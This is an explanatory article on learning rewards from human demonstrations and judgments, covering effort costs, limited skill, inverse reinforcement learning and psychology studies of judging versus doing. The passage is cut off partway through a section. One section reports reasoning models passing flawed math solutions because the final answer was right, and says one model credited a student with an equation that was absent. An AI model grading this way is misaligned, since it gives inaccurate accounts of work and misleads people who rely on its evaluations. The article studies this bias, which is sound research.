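# Why people judge behavior better than they demonstrate it: limited skill, effort costs, and learning rewards from imperfect demonstrations

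## Demonstrations, judgments and what a machine learns from each

Learning from human input is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from people instead of from a hand-written formula for success. People can give a *demonstration* by performing the task while a computer records them, or a *judgment* by evaluating finished behavior, usually by choosing the better of two examples.

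People are often better at judging a task than at doing it. Most people can see whether a backflip landed, but few can do one. The *performance–judgment gap* is the difference between how well a person can do a task and how well they can tell good attempts from bad ones. A program that copies demonstrations also copies the clumsiness and shortcuts in them, which a program trained on judgments may avoid. The first aim that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) list for their method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* is to work on tasks where people can recognize the behavior they want but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. One of their examples is a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one, which a person would struggle to steer. They used about an hour of human feedback to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

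### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a person steers a robot arm by joystick to carry a full cup across a table. At each moment there is a *state*: where the arm is, how fast it is moving, how the liquid sits in the cup. An *action* is what the person does next with the stick, and state and action together determine (perhaps with some chance involved) the next state. A *policy* is a rule for acting, which assigns a probability to every action in every state. A *reward* is a number for how good a state or an action is, and the *return* of a whole path is the sum of the rewards along it. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

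return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Researchers call a problem of this form a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement learning* uses trial and error to search for a policy with a high expected return. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes one of its oldest forms. The program runs its current policy, adds up the return, and shifts the policy to make actions that led to high returns more probable and actions that led to low returns less probable.

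All of this requires a reward. Chess has an obvious one, as Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody has such a formula for carrying coffee. It isn't clear, for example, how many points the arm should lose for a slosh that stays inside the rim, so engineers turn to people for guidance.

### Copying the actions or inferring the aim

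*Behavioral cloning* is the direct route. Engineers record pairs of states and actions and train a policy by supervised learning, the ordinary fitting of a model to labeled examples, to copy the demonstrator's actions. In the formulation of *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, training minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions:

loss = − Σ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy assigns to the recorded action a in the recorded state s. ALVINN, one of the first such systems, learned to follow lanes this way.

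The sum does not measure whether an action was good. If the person jerks the stick at the same spot every time, a policy that jerks at that spot has the lowest loss. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a review of self-driving systems, says that imitation carries over the expert's errors and that the learner has trouble finding strategies outside the range of what the expert did. Cloning can also fail, regardless of the person's skill, because the recordings do not cover the states the machine ends up in. Even so, *Physical AI* also reports tasks that were solved with human demonstrations but not with the competing reinforcement-learning methods.

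*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a person's aim, expressed as the reward function that best explains their observed behavior. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy for that reward. This is useful because a reward still applies in situations that nobody recorded. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps engineers used 110 million trips to infer what travelers care about in a route. Recommendations based on the inferred reward improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

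IRL has an *identifiability* problem, meaning that the data may be unable, even in principle, to single out one explanation among those that fit. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behavior optimal. Rawat and Rust give a subtler case, in which the reward of each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward fits anyone's behavior perfectly, however badly they steer, because it is higher for the actions they take more often.

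### Learning a reward from judgments

A *reward model* is a learned function that scores behavior and then supplies the reward for training a policy. Christiano and colleagues trained theirs on comparisons. A person watches two clips of the current policy's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie, or declares the pair incomparable, which removes it from the data. The reward model learns from these answers while the policy learns from the reward model's scores, and the updated policy produces the next clips. Contractors did the judging without having to control anything themselves. They averaged three to five seconds per pair, and a task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time.

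To get from choices to scores they used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices. If r(x) is the total predicted reward of clip x, the probability that a person prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))]

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a lead of 2 about 88 percent. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. Training adjusts r to make people's actual choices probable under the formula, by minimizing − Σ log P(chosen clip over rejected clip). The formula uses only differences in score, so the zero point is arbitrary.

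Under the formula alone, the predicted chance of a wrong answer falls toward zero as the gap in reward between two clips grows. Real people sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random.

### The Boltzmann-rational model

Bradley–Terry is a special case of an assumption that runs through most of this field. The *Boltzmann-rational model* has a person pick an option c with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

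P(c) = exp(β × value(c)) / Σ exp(β × value(c′))

The sum runs over all the person's options c′. The *rationality coefficient* β measures how reliably they pick better options. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best option.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and even switching a robot off can all be modeled as choices from a list of options. In a comparison, the options are the two clips on the screen, while in a demonstration they are all the paths the person could have shown, which nobody has written down. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about this unwritten list can distort the inferred reward. The model is still in use, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations,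 comparisons and corrections.

Economists derived the same formula differently. In Rawat and Rust's account, people always choose their best option, but the value of each option includes a random shock that an observer cannot see. If the shocks follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities take exactly the exponential form. Larger shocks correspond to a smaller β.

Researchers have often set β to 1 or another fixed value for every kind of input. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, objected that a demonstration may be much harder to give than an answer to a comparison, in which case β should be higher for the comparison. They estimated β by asking for feedback on four known rewards, five times each. In simulated grid worlds, the fitted β led to much better reward inference than β = 1 when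 the feedback was poor.

Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it, because a large assumed β makes the true reward look nearly impossible after a single mistake. If a person picks an option that is worse than the best available one by an amount Δ, that choice has a probability of at most exp(−βΔ) under the true reward.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that whether demonstrations or comparisons are more informative depends on how well people act. A near-perfect demonstration rules out more candidate rewards than a comparison does, because the demonstrated path is better than every alternative, not just one. When people act very suboptimally, comparisons are more informative, even at the same β.

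### What a demonstrator has to do and a judge does not

With a single β, everything that goes wrong in a demonstration counts as random error. Much of it is not random. A fuller account begins with the *task reward*: a number for how good an outcome or path is by the person's own standard, leaving out what it cost them to produce. The *effort cost* is that other part, the physical, mental or time cost that a demonstrator bears and weighs against task reward. A demonstrator picks, from the actions they can execute and under their beliefs about what those actions do, the behavior that maximizes task reward minus effort cost, plus random error:

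demonstration = the b in F that maximizes R(believed result of b) − C(b) + ε(b)

F is the set of behaviors the person can execute with this joystick and these hands, R the task reward, C the effort cost and ε the random error. For a judge, a good deal of this falls away. The behavior already exists and its result is on view, and the judge did not pay for it. A judge prefers x to y when

R(x) + η(x) > R(y) + η(y)

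where η is an error of the judge's own.

The cup example can be made concrete with invented numbers. The arm can take three paths, and the person can steer it along any of them and knows what the stick does.

| Path | Task reward | Effort cost | Person's ranking | Demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: smooth lift | 10 | 6 | first | no |
| B: detour | 7 | 2 | second | yes |
| C: dragging the cup | 3 | 1 | third | no |

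When shown all three, the person ranks A over B over C. When using the stick, they deliberately demonstrate B because it leaves the most reward after effort, though they still think A is the best way to carry the cup. An economist predicting this person's behavior would be right to count effort as part of the reward. But the robot will do the carrying from now on, and it won't bear the physical strain of using the stick.

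Some direct evidence indicates that the effort term is larger for demonstrators than for judges. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared twelve people who answered preference queries with twelve others who gave corrective demonstrations by moving a robot arm by hand. The average rating of physical demand was 3.8 for the queries and 31.7 for the demonstrations. The groups were small, and moving a robot arm by hand is more tiring than most ways of demonstrating, so the size of the gap will not carry over to a joystick, let alone a keyboard. The study found no sign that the queries required more mental work than the demonstrations.

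The formula also needs a separate term for the person's beliefs. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) observe in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a person who does not know how a robotic arm responds will steer it badly, and that a robot that treats their movements as intended can infer the wrong goal. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) had already presented an algorithm that infers a person's preferences together with their false beliefs and weakness for temptation. On simple grid-world problems, it reached the same kinds of conclusions as human observers, who attributed odd choices to ignorance or temptation rather than unexplained error.

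Some differences between how people act and what they prefer are harder to explain. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) cites research by Basu and colleagues suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. They may drive less timidly out of habit or to avoid arriving late. They may also want different things as passengers than as drivers. In that case, the task reward itself has changed, and correcting for effort or skill will not recover what they want as passengers from how they drive.

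### Why standard IRL stays near the demonstrator's level

Brown and colleagues argue that standard IRL does not solve the problem, even though it aims at what the person wants. The usual algorithms look for a reward under which the demonstrations are near-optimal. Given recordings of path B, such an algorithm returns a reward that ranks B at or near the top. Reinforcement learning on that reward then produces B, or something no better. The true task reward, which ranks A highest, fits the recordings badly because it implies that they all make the same mistake.

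More recordings make this worse. A person who saves effort errs in the same direction every time, so each new recording of B is further evidence for the wrong reward. Random slips, by contrast, go in different directions, and the popular maximum-entropy version of IRL, which is based on the Boltzmann-rational model, tolerates a limited number of them.

Still, the ceiling comes from the assumption about the person, not from inferring a reward. *SPLASH!* (2025) argues for IRL on the ground that if the learned reward captures the demonstrator's true intention, optimizing it can yield better behavior than the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues agree that this is possible in principle and cite a 2008 proof by Syed and Schapire that a learner can be guaranteed to beat the demonstrator. The proof requires someone to know already which features of behavior raise or lower the true reward. For the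 cup, an engineer would have to specify beforehand that spilling is bad and smoothness is good, which is a fair part of what the demonstrations were meant to teach.

Hong and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, it is always possible to construct a demonstrator who differs very little from the assumed human model and yet leads the algorithm to a badly wrong reward. They consider that construction contrived. They also prove that under a smoothness condition, which many natural biases satisfy in their experiments, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Making the model more accurate then steadily lowers the limit on the reward error. But a model that leaves out effort is very inaccurate for someone who takes the detour every time, so the bound still allows a large error in the reward inferred from that person.

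Behavior alone doesn't show which part of the model is wrong, because the same path can come from an odd reward and accurate beliefs or from a sensible reward and false beliefs. Researchers need some other information to tell these apart. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, who could be assumed to want to win. With the reward fixed, the researchers could infer what the players believed about their own serves. A robot's engineers usually need to do the reverse and infer an unknown reward from known beliefs and effort, but they seldom know either. Brown and colleagues therefore added judgments to the demonstrations, in the form of a ranking. Once a person has ranked demonstration A above demonstration B, a reward that favors B no longer fits.

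## Evidence that people can judge what they cannot do

A person's ranking of two paths helps only if they can tell which is better, even when the better one is beyond their own skill. Psychologists have tested this ability in singing, speech, sport and school mathematics, mostly for reasons unrelated to machines. People judged better than they performed on some of these tasks, did both about equally well on others, and in a few cases performed better than they judged.

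Judging can be easier than doing in the sense that people are right more often or that they finish sooner. If they are right more often, their judgments contain better information than their demonstrations. Speed alone lets them make more judgments in the same time, but each one is no more reliable than a demonstration would have been. An experiment that measures only accuracy or only time can therefore mislead readers about how much easier judging is.

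### Why judging should be easier

Checking an answer can take less work than finding one, because the checker tests a single candidate instead of searching among many. For example, someone who has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 can try the primes in order and will succeed at the 23rd, which is 83. Someone who is given 83 × 97 can check it with one multiplication.

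The *generation–verification gap* is machine-learning researchers' name for the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and checking one. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) traces one form of it to the distinction in computer science between P, roughly the problems that are quick to solve, and NP, roughly those whose solutions are quick to check. The paper claims that for many problems, finding a solution is provably harder than checking one. That is too strong if it refers to P and NP, because most computer scientists believe the two classes differ but nobody has proved it.

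People can often recognize something they cannot recall. *Recall* means retrieving something unaided, such as a former colleague's name, and *recognition* means picking the name from a list. Many psychologists think the two rely on related but partly distinct mechanisms. Recognition requires only enough memory to tell the right name from the wrong ones on the list, so its difficulty depends on the alternatives. Davidson and colleagues point out that it is much easier to reject Banana as the capital of France than to reject London.

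In one set of experiments, researchers trained language models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could verify a fact before they could state it. When the researchers changed the fact in the training data, the models began stating the new answer but still accepted the old one too. Good judgment also requires rejecting wrong answers, so a test of it has to include wrong answers that look right.

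Physical skills add the body. Hutchins, Larrouy-Maestri and Peretz (2014), in *Singing ability is rooted in vocal-motor control of pitch*, break the singing of a single note into steps. The singer has to hear the pitch, work out how to set the voice to produce it, and carry that out. If a failure at any step spoils the note, then

P(sings it right) = P(hears it right) × P(finds the right setting, having heard it) × P(carries it out, having found it)

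If each of the three steps is 90 percent accurate (an invented figure), the singer gets about 73 percent of notes right, while a listener, who only has to hear the note, gets 90 percent. This account implies that nobody can sing more accurately than they hear.

### Poor singers with good ears

People often call bad singers "tone deaf", which implies that the problem is their hearing. Pfordresher and Brown (2007), in *Poor-Pitch Singing in the Absence of "Tone Deafness"*, tested this on 79 students without musical training, who listened to four-note sequences and sang them back. Ten of them missed the target by an average of more than a semitone, the distance between neighboring piano keys. The first 40 students also took a listening test, in which they heard two tones two seconds apart and said whether they were the same or different. When the tones differed, the gap ranged from a quarter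 of a semitone to eight semitones.

The poor singers did about as well on the listening test as the good ones. Across the 40 students, listening accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the size of singing errors (−0.02). But only six of the ten poor singers took the listening test, and one of them did badly on it. With a group that small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

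Poor singers were consistently sharp or consistently flat, whether a sequence began on a low note or a high one. They also made the steps between notes too small, but got the direction of the melody right about 92 percent of the time, as often as good singers did. Pfordresher and Brown conclude that these people connect pitches to the wrong vocal actions. If a machine learned from their recordings, adding more recordings would not remove the error, for the same reason that more recordings of path B do not reveal path A. Pfordresher and Nolan (2019) note that such a deficit can hinder imitation of pitch in speech as well as in music.

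The students had good ears but did not judge their own singing accurately. For the later part of the experiment, Pfordresher and Brown picked people who said they could not imitate a pitch, hoping to find more poor singers. Of these 39 people, 4 were poor singers (10 percent), compared with 6 of the 40 students who had not been screened (15 percent). Judging a performance and judging one's own ability are evidently separate skills.

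Listening and singing tests are scored in different units, so their scores cannot show how large the gap between the two skills is. To measure it, Hutchins and Peretz had people match a target note with their voice or with a *slider*, a touch-sensitive strip that produces a different pitch depending on where a finger presses it. People could try repeatedly and replay the target. Using the slider takes little motor skill, so errors with it mostly reflect how well people hear pitch. BRAMS's *A Frog in your throat or in your ear?* (2012), a summary from the Montreal laboratory where Hutchins and Peretz worked, reports that the 25 non-musicians were 97 percent accurate with the slider and 59 percent accurate with the voice. The 13 musicians were close to perfect with both.

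A second experiment added a task in which 31 non-musicians sang back recordings of their own voice. Two could not match notes even with the slider, and six could match them with the slider but not with their voice. Another eleven could copy their own voice but not the synthetic one, which suggests they had trouble translating between kinds of sound. So 17 of the 19 people who had some difficulty could hear notes well enough to match them with the slider.

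People may have been more accurate with the slider only because it made their mistakes easier to hear. Most listeners do not notice that a voice is out of tune until it is off by 50 cents (a cent is a hundredth of a semitone), but they notice an error of 20 to 30 cents in an instrument. Hutchins and colleagues therefore built a slider that played each person's own recorded voice at different pitches. The 22 non-musicians in this experiment were still significantly more accurate with the slider than when singing, and their average slider error was only 13 cents. People who matched single notes well with the voice also tended to sing "Happy Birthday" in tune, but accuracy on the slider did not predict whether they sang it in tune.

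This is strong evidence for an accuracy gap, and participants could retry as often as they liked with either instrument. However, the more accurate slider trials took longer on average than the vocal ones, because people pressed, listened and adjusted until they were satisfied.

Occasional singers make some of their pitch errors because they sing too fast. *Singing proficiency in the general population* (Dalla Bella, Giguère and Peretz, 2007) found that they sang a song faster than professionals and made more pitch errors. When 15 non-musicians sang the same song slowly, most were as accurate as the professionals. Two still made many pitch errors, although their pitch perception was unimpaired. For most of the group, a demonstration recorded at normal speed would therefore have understated how accurately they could sing.

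### Children who reject their own mispronunciation

In 1960, Jean Berko and Roger Brown described a child who called his inflatable plastic fish a "fis". He rejected the word when adults asked whether it was his "fis", but when they asked whether it was his fish, he agreed and called it his "fis" again. He could hear a difference between the two sounds that he could not reliably produce in his own speech.

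The case involves only one child and a few sentences, and it can be read in more than one way. *Learning to Pronounce First Words in Three Languages*, which describes a computer model of an infant learning to speak, connects the case to evidence that young children do not monitor the sound of their own speech. A child in this situation insists both that he hears the difference when an adult speaks and that he did not say the wrong form himself. On this reading, he judges other people's speech well but does not judge his own at all. This matters less for training machines, where the judge usually watches a recording of someone or something else.

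Other experiments separate hearing an error from being able to fix it. *Perception-production relations in later development of American English rhotics* describes one in which Terband and colleagues played Dutch-speaking children aged four to eight their own vowels with the sound altered. Children with typical speech adjusted their pronunciation to cancel the change. Children with a speech sound disorder did not, and on one of the two altered components they moved in the opposite direction. They seem to have heard the alteration, since they reacted to it, but could not turn what they heard into the right movement. Other interpretations are possible, because reacting in the wrong direction is weak evidence that a child knew what was wrong.

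People who perform well do not always judge well. *Perception-production relationship in children with phonological disorder during speech therapy* cites studies in which children spoke accurately but did poorly on tests of speech perception. The multiplication formula for singing does not allow for this pattern. The children may have found the tests confusing, or they may no longer have needed to listen carefully to produce sounds they had practiced.

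### School mathematics, where judging saves time

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, measured accuracy and time. They gave each of 195 adults in the United States three school mathematics problems to solve and nine written solutions to grade. No one saw the same problem twice, and half of the participants graded first. Participants earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct item.

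Graders marked solutions from 0 to 3. A mark counted as correct if it was 3 for a flawless solution or lower for a flawed one. Some flawed solutions ended in a wrong answer. Others reached the right answer by bad reasoning, which the researchers created by shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, removing a premise from the problem, or having a language model write a circular argument.

| Task | Accuracy |
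|---|---|
| Solving a problem | 80.8% |
| Grading a sound solution | 83.1% |
| Grading a wrong answer with flawed reasoning | 80.3% |
| Grading a right answer with flawed reasoning | 74.5% |

People spent significantly less time on every kind of grading than on solving, but they were at most 2.3 percentage points more accurate when grading. When they graded right answers with flawed reasoning, they were 6.3 points less accurate than when solving.

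Even the small gain probably flatters the graders. Someone who has no idea how to solve a problem will rarely write down the right number by luck, but someone who has no idea whether a solution is sound can guess. A rough correction supposes that graders know the verdict on a fraction k of the solutions and guess on the rest, passing a proportion g of those as flawless:

sound solutions passed = k + (1 − k)g

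flawed solutions passed = (1 − k)g

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves k. People passed 83.1 percent of the sound solutions and 19.7 percent of those with a wrong answer, so k is about 63 percent. They passed 25.5 percent of the solutions with a right answer but flawed reasoning, which makes k about 58 percent. Both figures are well below the 80.8 percent for solving. Real graders are often somewhere between knowing and guessing, so k is not a precise measure of what they knew. But these numbers give little support to the claim that people judge school mathematics better than they solve it.

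The most likely reason is that checking such a solution takes much the same knowledge as finding it. The solution has only a few steps to find, and a grader has to follow all of them. When the researchers had deleted a step, accuracy was close to chance, perhaps because graders filled in the gap without noticing.

The experiment can show only so much about judging things one cannot do, because Sun and colleagues chose problems to suit their participants, who could solve four out of five of them. Problems that almost nobody in the group could solve would test this more directly, and the results could differ in either direction. Graders might lack the knowledge to follow the solution, or they might find following it far easier than inventing it.

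The same researchers tested nine *reasoning models*, language models that generate long chains of steps before they answer. Each model solved at least 94.7 percent of the problems, but all of them did worse at grading solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. OpenAI's o1 graded 25.2 percent of these solutions correctly, GPT-5 graded 51.6 percent, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, graded 83.4 percent. The models also generated more text when grading these solutions than when solving the problems, whereas people spent less time grading than solving.

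One of the flawed solutions concerned a boy with 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. It used an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to justify the answer, 20, without ever working out the number of trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation that was not there. Sun and colleagues attribute failures like this to an *answer confirmation bias*, in which a model that can easily reach the right answer gives too much weight to finding it at the end of a solution.

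Sun and colleagues tested the explanation in four models whose internal workings are open to researchers. They took flawed solutions that a model had passed and replaced its internal activations at the final answer with those for an answer that was one too high. This flipped the verdict in 52 to 86 percent of cases, depending on the model, so the presence of a right answer was a cause of the lenient marks. They suspect that training which rewards correct final answers causes this leniency, but they did not vary the training to find out.

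The percentages for people and models are only loosely comparable, because the problems for people all came from a collection of elementary word problems, while the models also graded solutions to harder mathematics, where they did worse. Still, the results are a reason not to treat the generation–verification gap as a law, since these models were very good at producing answers but less good at checking the reasoning behind them.

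### When judging depends on doing

If performing a task teaches people things that watching doesn't, the best judges may be the people who can do it. In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008) asked professional players, novices, and coaches and sports journalists to watch free throws and predict whether the ball would go in. The coaches and journalists had about as much experience of watching the game as the players did. The players predicted earlier and more accurately than both other groups. Their advantage appeared before the ball visibly left the shooter's hands, so they must have been reading the shooter's body movements.

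Begley, in *Brainy Empathy on the Basketball Court*, reports a success rate of two-thirds for the players, 44 percent for the coaches and writers, and 40 percent for the novices. The last two figures are below the 50 percent expected from guessing between in and out, so the scoring probably involved more than that choice. Despite all their hours of watching, the coaches and writers did only slightly better than the novices.

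Brain measurements fit the idea that players draw on their own knowledge of the movement. When players, coaches and journalists watched a shot, the part of the brain that controls movement became more excitable, but only the players showed activation with a specific timing. None of this proves that playing made them better judges. Professional players are highly selected, and a good eye for movement may have helped them become professionals.

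A more basic reason not to count the experiment against the performance–judgment gap is that the players were predicting the result of an unfinished action. Experts have an advantage before the ball lands, but afterward a novice can tell as well as a professional whether it went in. The experts' advantage therefore matters when a judge sees only part of an action. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and a clip of a shot that length could easily end with the ball in the air.

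Learning to do something may help people judge it from very early in life. *Early recognition of familiar word-forms as a function of production skills* cites a series of studies of infants between 6 and 18 months in which growing skill at producing speech sounds went with better processing of the sounds they heard. The usual interpretation is that babbling teaches infants how it feels to make sounds, which strengthens their memory for those sounds.

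Some people perform badly because they perceive badly. People with *congenital amusia* have normal hearing and understand language but have trouble perceiving music. Pfordresher and Brown mention a study by Ayotte and colleagues in which listeners rated such people's singing of familiar melodies as less accurate than other people's. Asking them to judge melodies would not make up for their poor singing. In research on the wider population, some researchers have found that people who hear pitch better also sing it better, and others have found no relation. Hutchins and colleagues doubt that poor hearing explains most poor singing, because people's errors in singing pitch are often much larger than their errors in perceiving it.

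### Which tasks should have a large gap

The gap between judging and doing should be largest when physical ability limits performance and the result is easy to see. The slider experiments come close to isolating that case, and doing a backflip or controlling a robot arm with a joystick has the same structure. In intellectual work, the nearest equivalent is a problem whose answer is slow to find but quick to check, such as finding the factors of 8,051. School mathematics problems don't give judges much of an advantage because the answers don't take long enough to find, and a grader has to redo much of the work to check them.

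The gap between how well people judge and how well they perform also depends on how fine the differences are. It can be wide when they compare a clumsy attempt with a decent one, and can disappear when they compare two good ones. For example, most listeners do not notice a voice that is 30 cents flat, so their judgments could help correct a singer who is a semitone (100 cents) out but would be of little use for the last 30 cents. Experiments that use only obviously bad alternatives will overstate the gap.

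Second chances tend to narrow the gap, because they let a performer use their own judgment. Suppose that someone succeeds on one attempt in five and always recognizes a success. If their attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ

which is 67 percent for five attempts and 89 percent for ten. They can then hand over the attempt that worked. This does little for a singer who is always flat, since the tenth attempt will probably be as flat as the first. Nor does it help someone who is steering a full cup across a table and has to get each moment right as it comes. A person who types an answer can revise it until it satisfies them, so the gap in their case depends a good deal on how long they are willing to keep revising.

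## Demonstrators who aim well but execute badly

Suppose the person steering the full cup knows the best path and understands the controls, but has an unsteady hand. The simplest model of limited skill treats each slip as a random error in *execution*, where the person aims at one action but produces another. If the slips aren't biased in any direction, they tend to cancel out over many recordings, and a machine can work out what the person was aiming at.

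Limited skill also changes what people aim at, because they know how often they fail.

### Showing the path one can manage

In the cup example, path A (the smooth lift) has a task reward of 10 and path B (the detour) has 7. Leave effort out this time, and suppose that a person's attempt at A succeeds 40 percent of the time and otherwise spills the coffee, which scores 0. They can steer B without fail. The expected task rewards are

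A: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4

B: 7

A sensible person therefore demonstrates B, even though they prefer a successful A. They would switch to A only if they could succeed at it more than 70 percent of the time.

A robot that can manage A 95 percent of the time should expect 9.5 from it, but nothing in the recordings indicates that A is worth trying. The person in them steadily takes the same detour every time, so an algorithm that measures skill by consistency would rate this person as an expert.

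Engineers who knew the 40 percent figure could interpret the choice correctly. They could infer only that 0.4 × R(A) is less than 7, so R(A) is below 17.5, which is consistent with the true value of 10. If they assumed that the person could do A as reliably as B, they would wrongly conclude that R(A) is below 7. A joystick that cannot produce path A at all would lead to the same recordings for a different reason.

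Most methods for learning from people of unequal skill account for execution errors, which show up in the data. They do much less to account for paths that people avoid.

### One β for everybody

In the Boltzmann-rational model, β describes how often a person slips. Ghosal and colleagues varied it between kinds of feedback, but it can also vary between people. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator i a separate value βᵢ. When actions have certain outcomes, the log-likelihood of all the recordings is

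log L = Σᵢ Σ_τ [βᵢ r(τ) − log Σ_τ′ exp(βᵢ r(τ′))]

Here τ runs over the paths that demonstrator i recorded, τ′ runs over all the paths they could have taken, and r is the total reward of a path. Maximum-likelihood IRL searches for the r that maximizes this sum. The first term grows when recorded paths get more reward, and the second term lowers the sum when every path gets more reward.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as drops spilled and seconds taken. Training then changes the weights in proportion to

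Σᵢ βᵢ × (i's average features − the average features that the model predicts for i)

For the same discrepancy, someone with a β of 4 has eight times as much influence as someone with a β of 0.5.

If engineers set β to 1 for every demonstrator, this weighting disappears, and training stops when the predicted features match the demonstrators' average. Since the return is a weighted sum of the same features, Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the resulting policy earns exactly the demonstrators' average return. With one expert and nine novices, the policy's return is higher than the novices' average by only a tenth of the gap between that average and the expert's return.

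That policy reproduces the spread of people's behavior, including their slips. A program that maximizes the learned reward instead can beat the average, but only if the reward has roughly the right proportions, and unequal skill also distorts those proportions. Suppose that bumping a plate lowers the reward by 1 point and spilling the coffee lowers it by 2. An expert with a β of 4 records only situations where the arm might bump a plate, and a novice with a β of 0.5 records only situations where the coffee might spill. Under the model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the better action is β times the difference in reward. This is 4 for the expert, who avoids the plate 98 percent of the time, and 1 for the novice, who avoids the spill 73 percent of the time. With β set to 1 for both, the algorithm infers that a bump lowers the reward by 4 points and a spill by 1, so a robot trained on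 that reward would spill the coffee to avoid bumping a plate.

Dividing each figure by the person's own β gives the correct costs, but only if β is known. Doubling the reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so one person's recordings are enough to estimate only the product of reward and β. Estimating skill therefore depends on different people facing the same choices. If the novice had also faced the plate, comparing their log odds of 0.5 with the expert's 4 would have shown that the expert was eight times as reliable.

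### Why frequent mistakes earn a high reward

Maximum likelihood raises the estimated reward of anything people do more often than the model predicts, whether or not it is good. Beliaev and Pedarsani illustrate this in a simulated grid world where the true reward lies in three corners. Their flawed demonstrators went to the top left corner too often, and standard IRL assigned that corner too much reward.

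Giving each demonstrator a separate β does not necessarily solve the problem. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, using a choice between two actions. One demonstrator nearly always picks the better action, while several others always pick the worse one. The algorithm reduces the influence of each poor demonstrator by assigning a lower β, but enough of them still outweigh the good one. Suppose the good demonstrator is right 90 percent of the time and has a β of 4, while the others have a β of 0.5. If everyone provides the same amount of data, the algorithm favors the worse action once there are seven poor demonstrators.

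Estimating β from the data would not help here. The lowest possible value, 0, means that a person chooses at random, which poorly explains someone who makes the same choice every time. A reward function that favors that choice fits the data much better.

### Recovering the path that a pilot meant to fly

When a skilled person attempts the same thing repeatedly, their errors may vary enough to be removed. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, tried to remove them from a small number of helicopter stunts flown by an expert pilot. Perfect demonstrations of such stunts are hard or impossible to get, but Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) observe that repeated attempts are often "suboptimal in different ways", so together they may contain the path the pilot intended.

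Averaging the recordings second by second would not recover it, because the pilot's timing varies. If the helicopter is upside down after three seconds in one recording and after four in another, the average at three seconds mixes two different stages of the flip. *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* therefore treats each recording as a noisy observation of one hidden path, stretched or squeezed in time. An algorithm called expectation–maximization estimates the path and the timing together:

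1. Dynamic programming, an efficient search method, finds the stretching that best lines up each recording with the current estimate of the intended path.
2. A Kalman smoother, which estimates an object's motion from noisy readings before and after each moment, uses the aligned recordings to improve the estimate of the path.
3. The algorithm updates its estimates of quantities such as the amount of noise and repeats the process until the answers settle.

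Engineers can also build in what they know about a stunt, for instance that an in-place flip should stay in place.

The autonomous helicopter outperformed the pilot's demonstrations in every case. It flew the first autonomous loops and a complete airshow. It did better partly because it had a better target path. The researchers also used the aligned recordings to learn how the helicopter responds near that path, which greatly improved its control.

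The gain from combining recordings has a simple form. Suppose every recording misses the intended path by the same amount b, plus an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of the average of n recordings is

b² + σ²/n

If σ is 50 centimeters, averaging 25 recordings reduces the random error in the average to 10 centimeters. But if the pilot always flies 30 centimeters too low, averaging doesn't remove that error. Averaging also works only if the pilot attempts the intended path.

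### Estimating each demonstrator's expertise

With recordings from many people, it helps to know whose to trust. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate this from the recordings and a label for who made each one. Their method is a form of behavioral cloning. A person with expertise ρ, between 0 and 1, follows the best policy π in a fraction ρ of cases and otherwise picks an action at random:

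P(action a in state s) = ρ × π(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions)

If one of four actions is clearly best, a demonstrator with an expertise of 0.9 takes it 92.5 percent of the time, and one with an expertise of 0.2 takes it 40 percent of the time.

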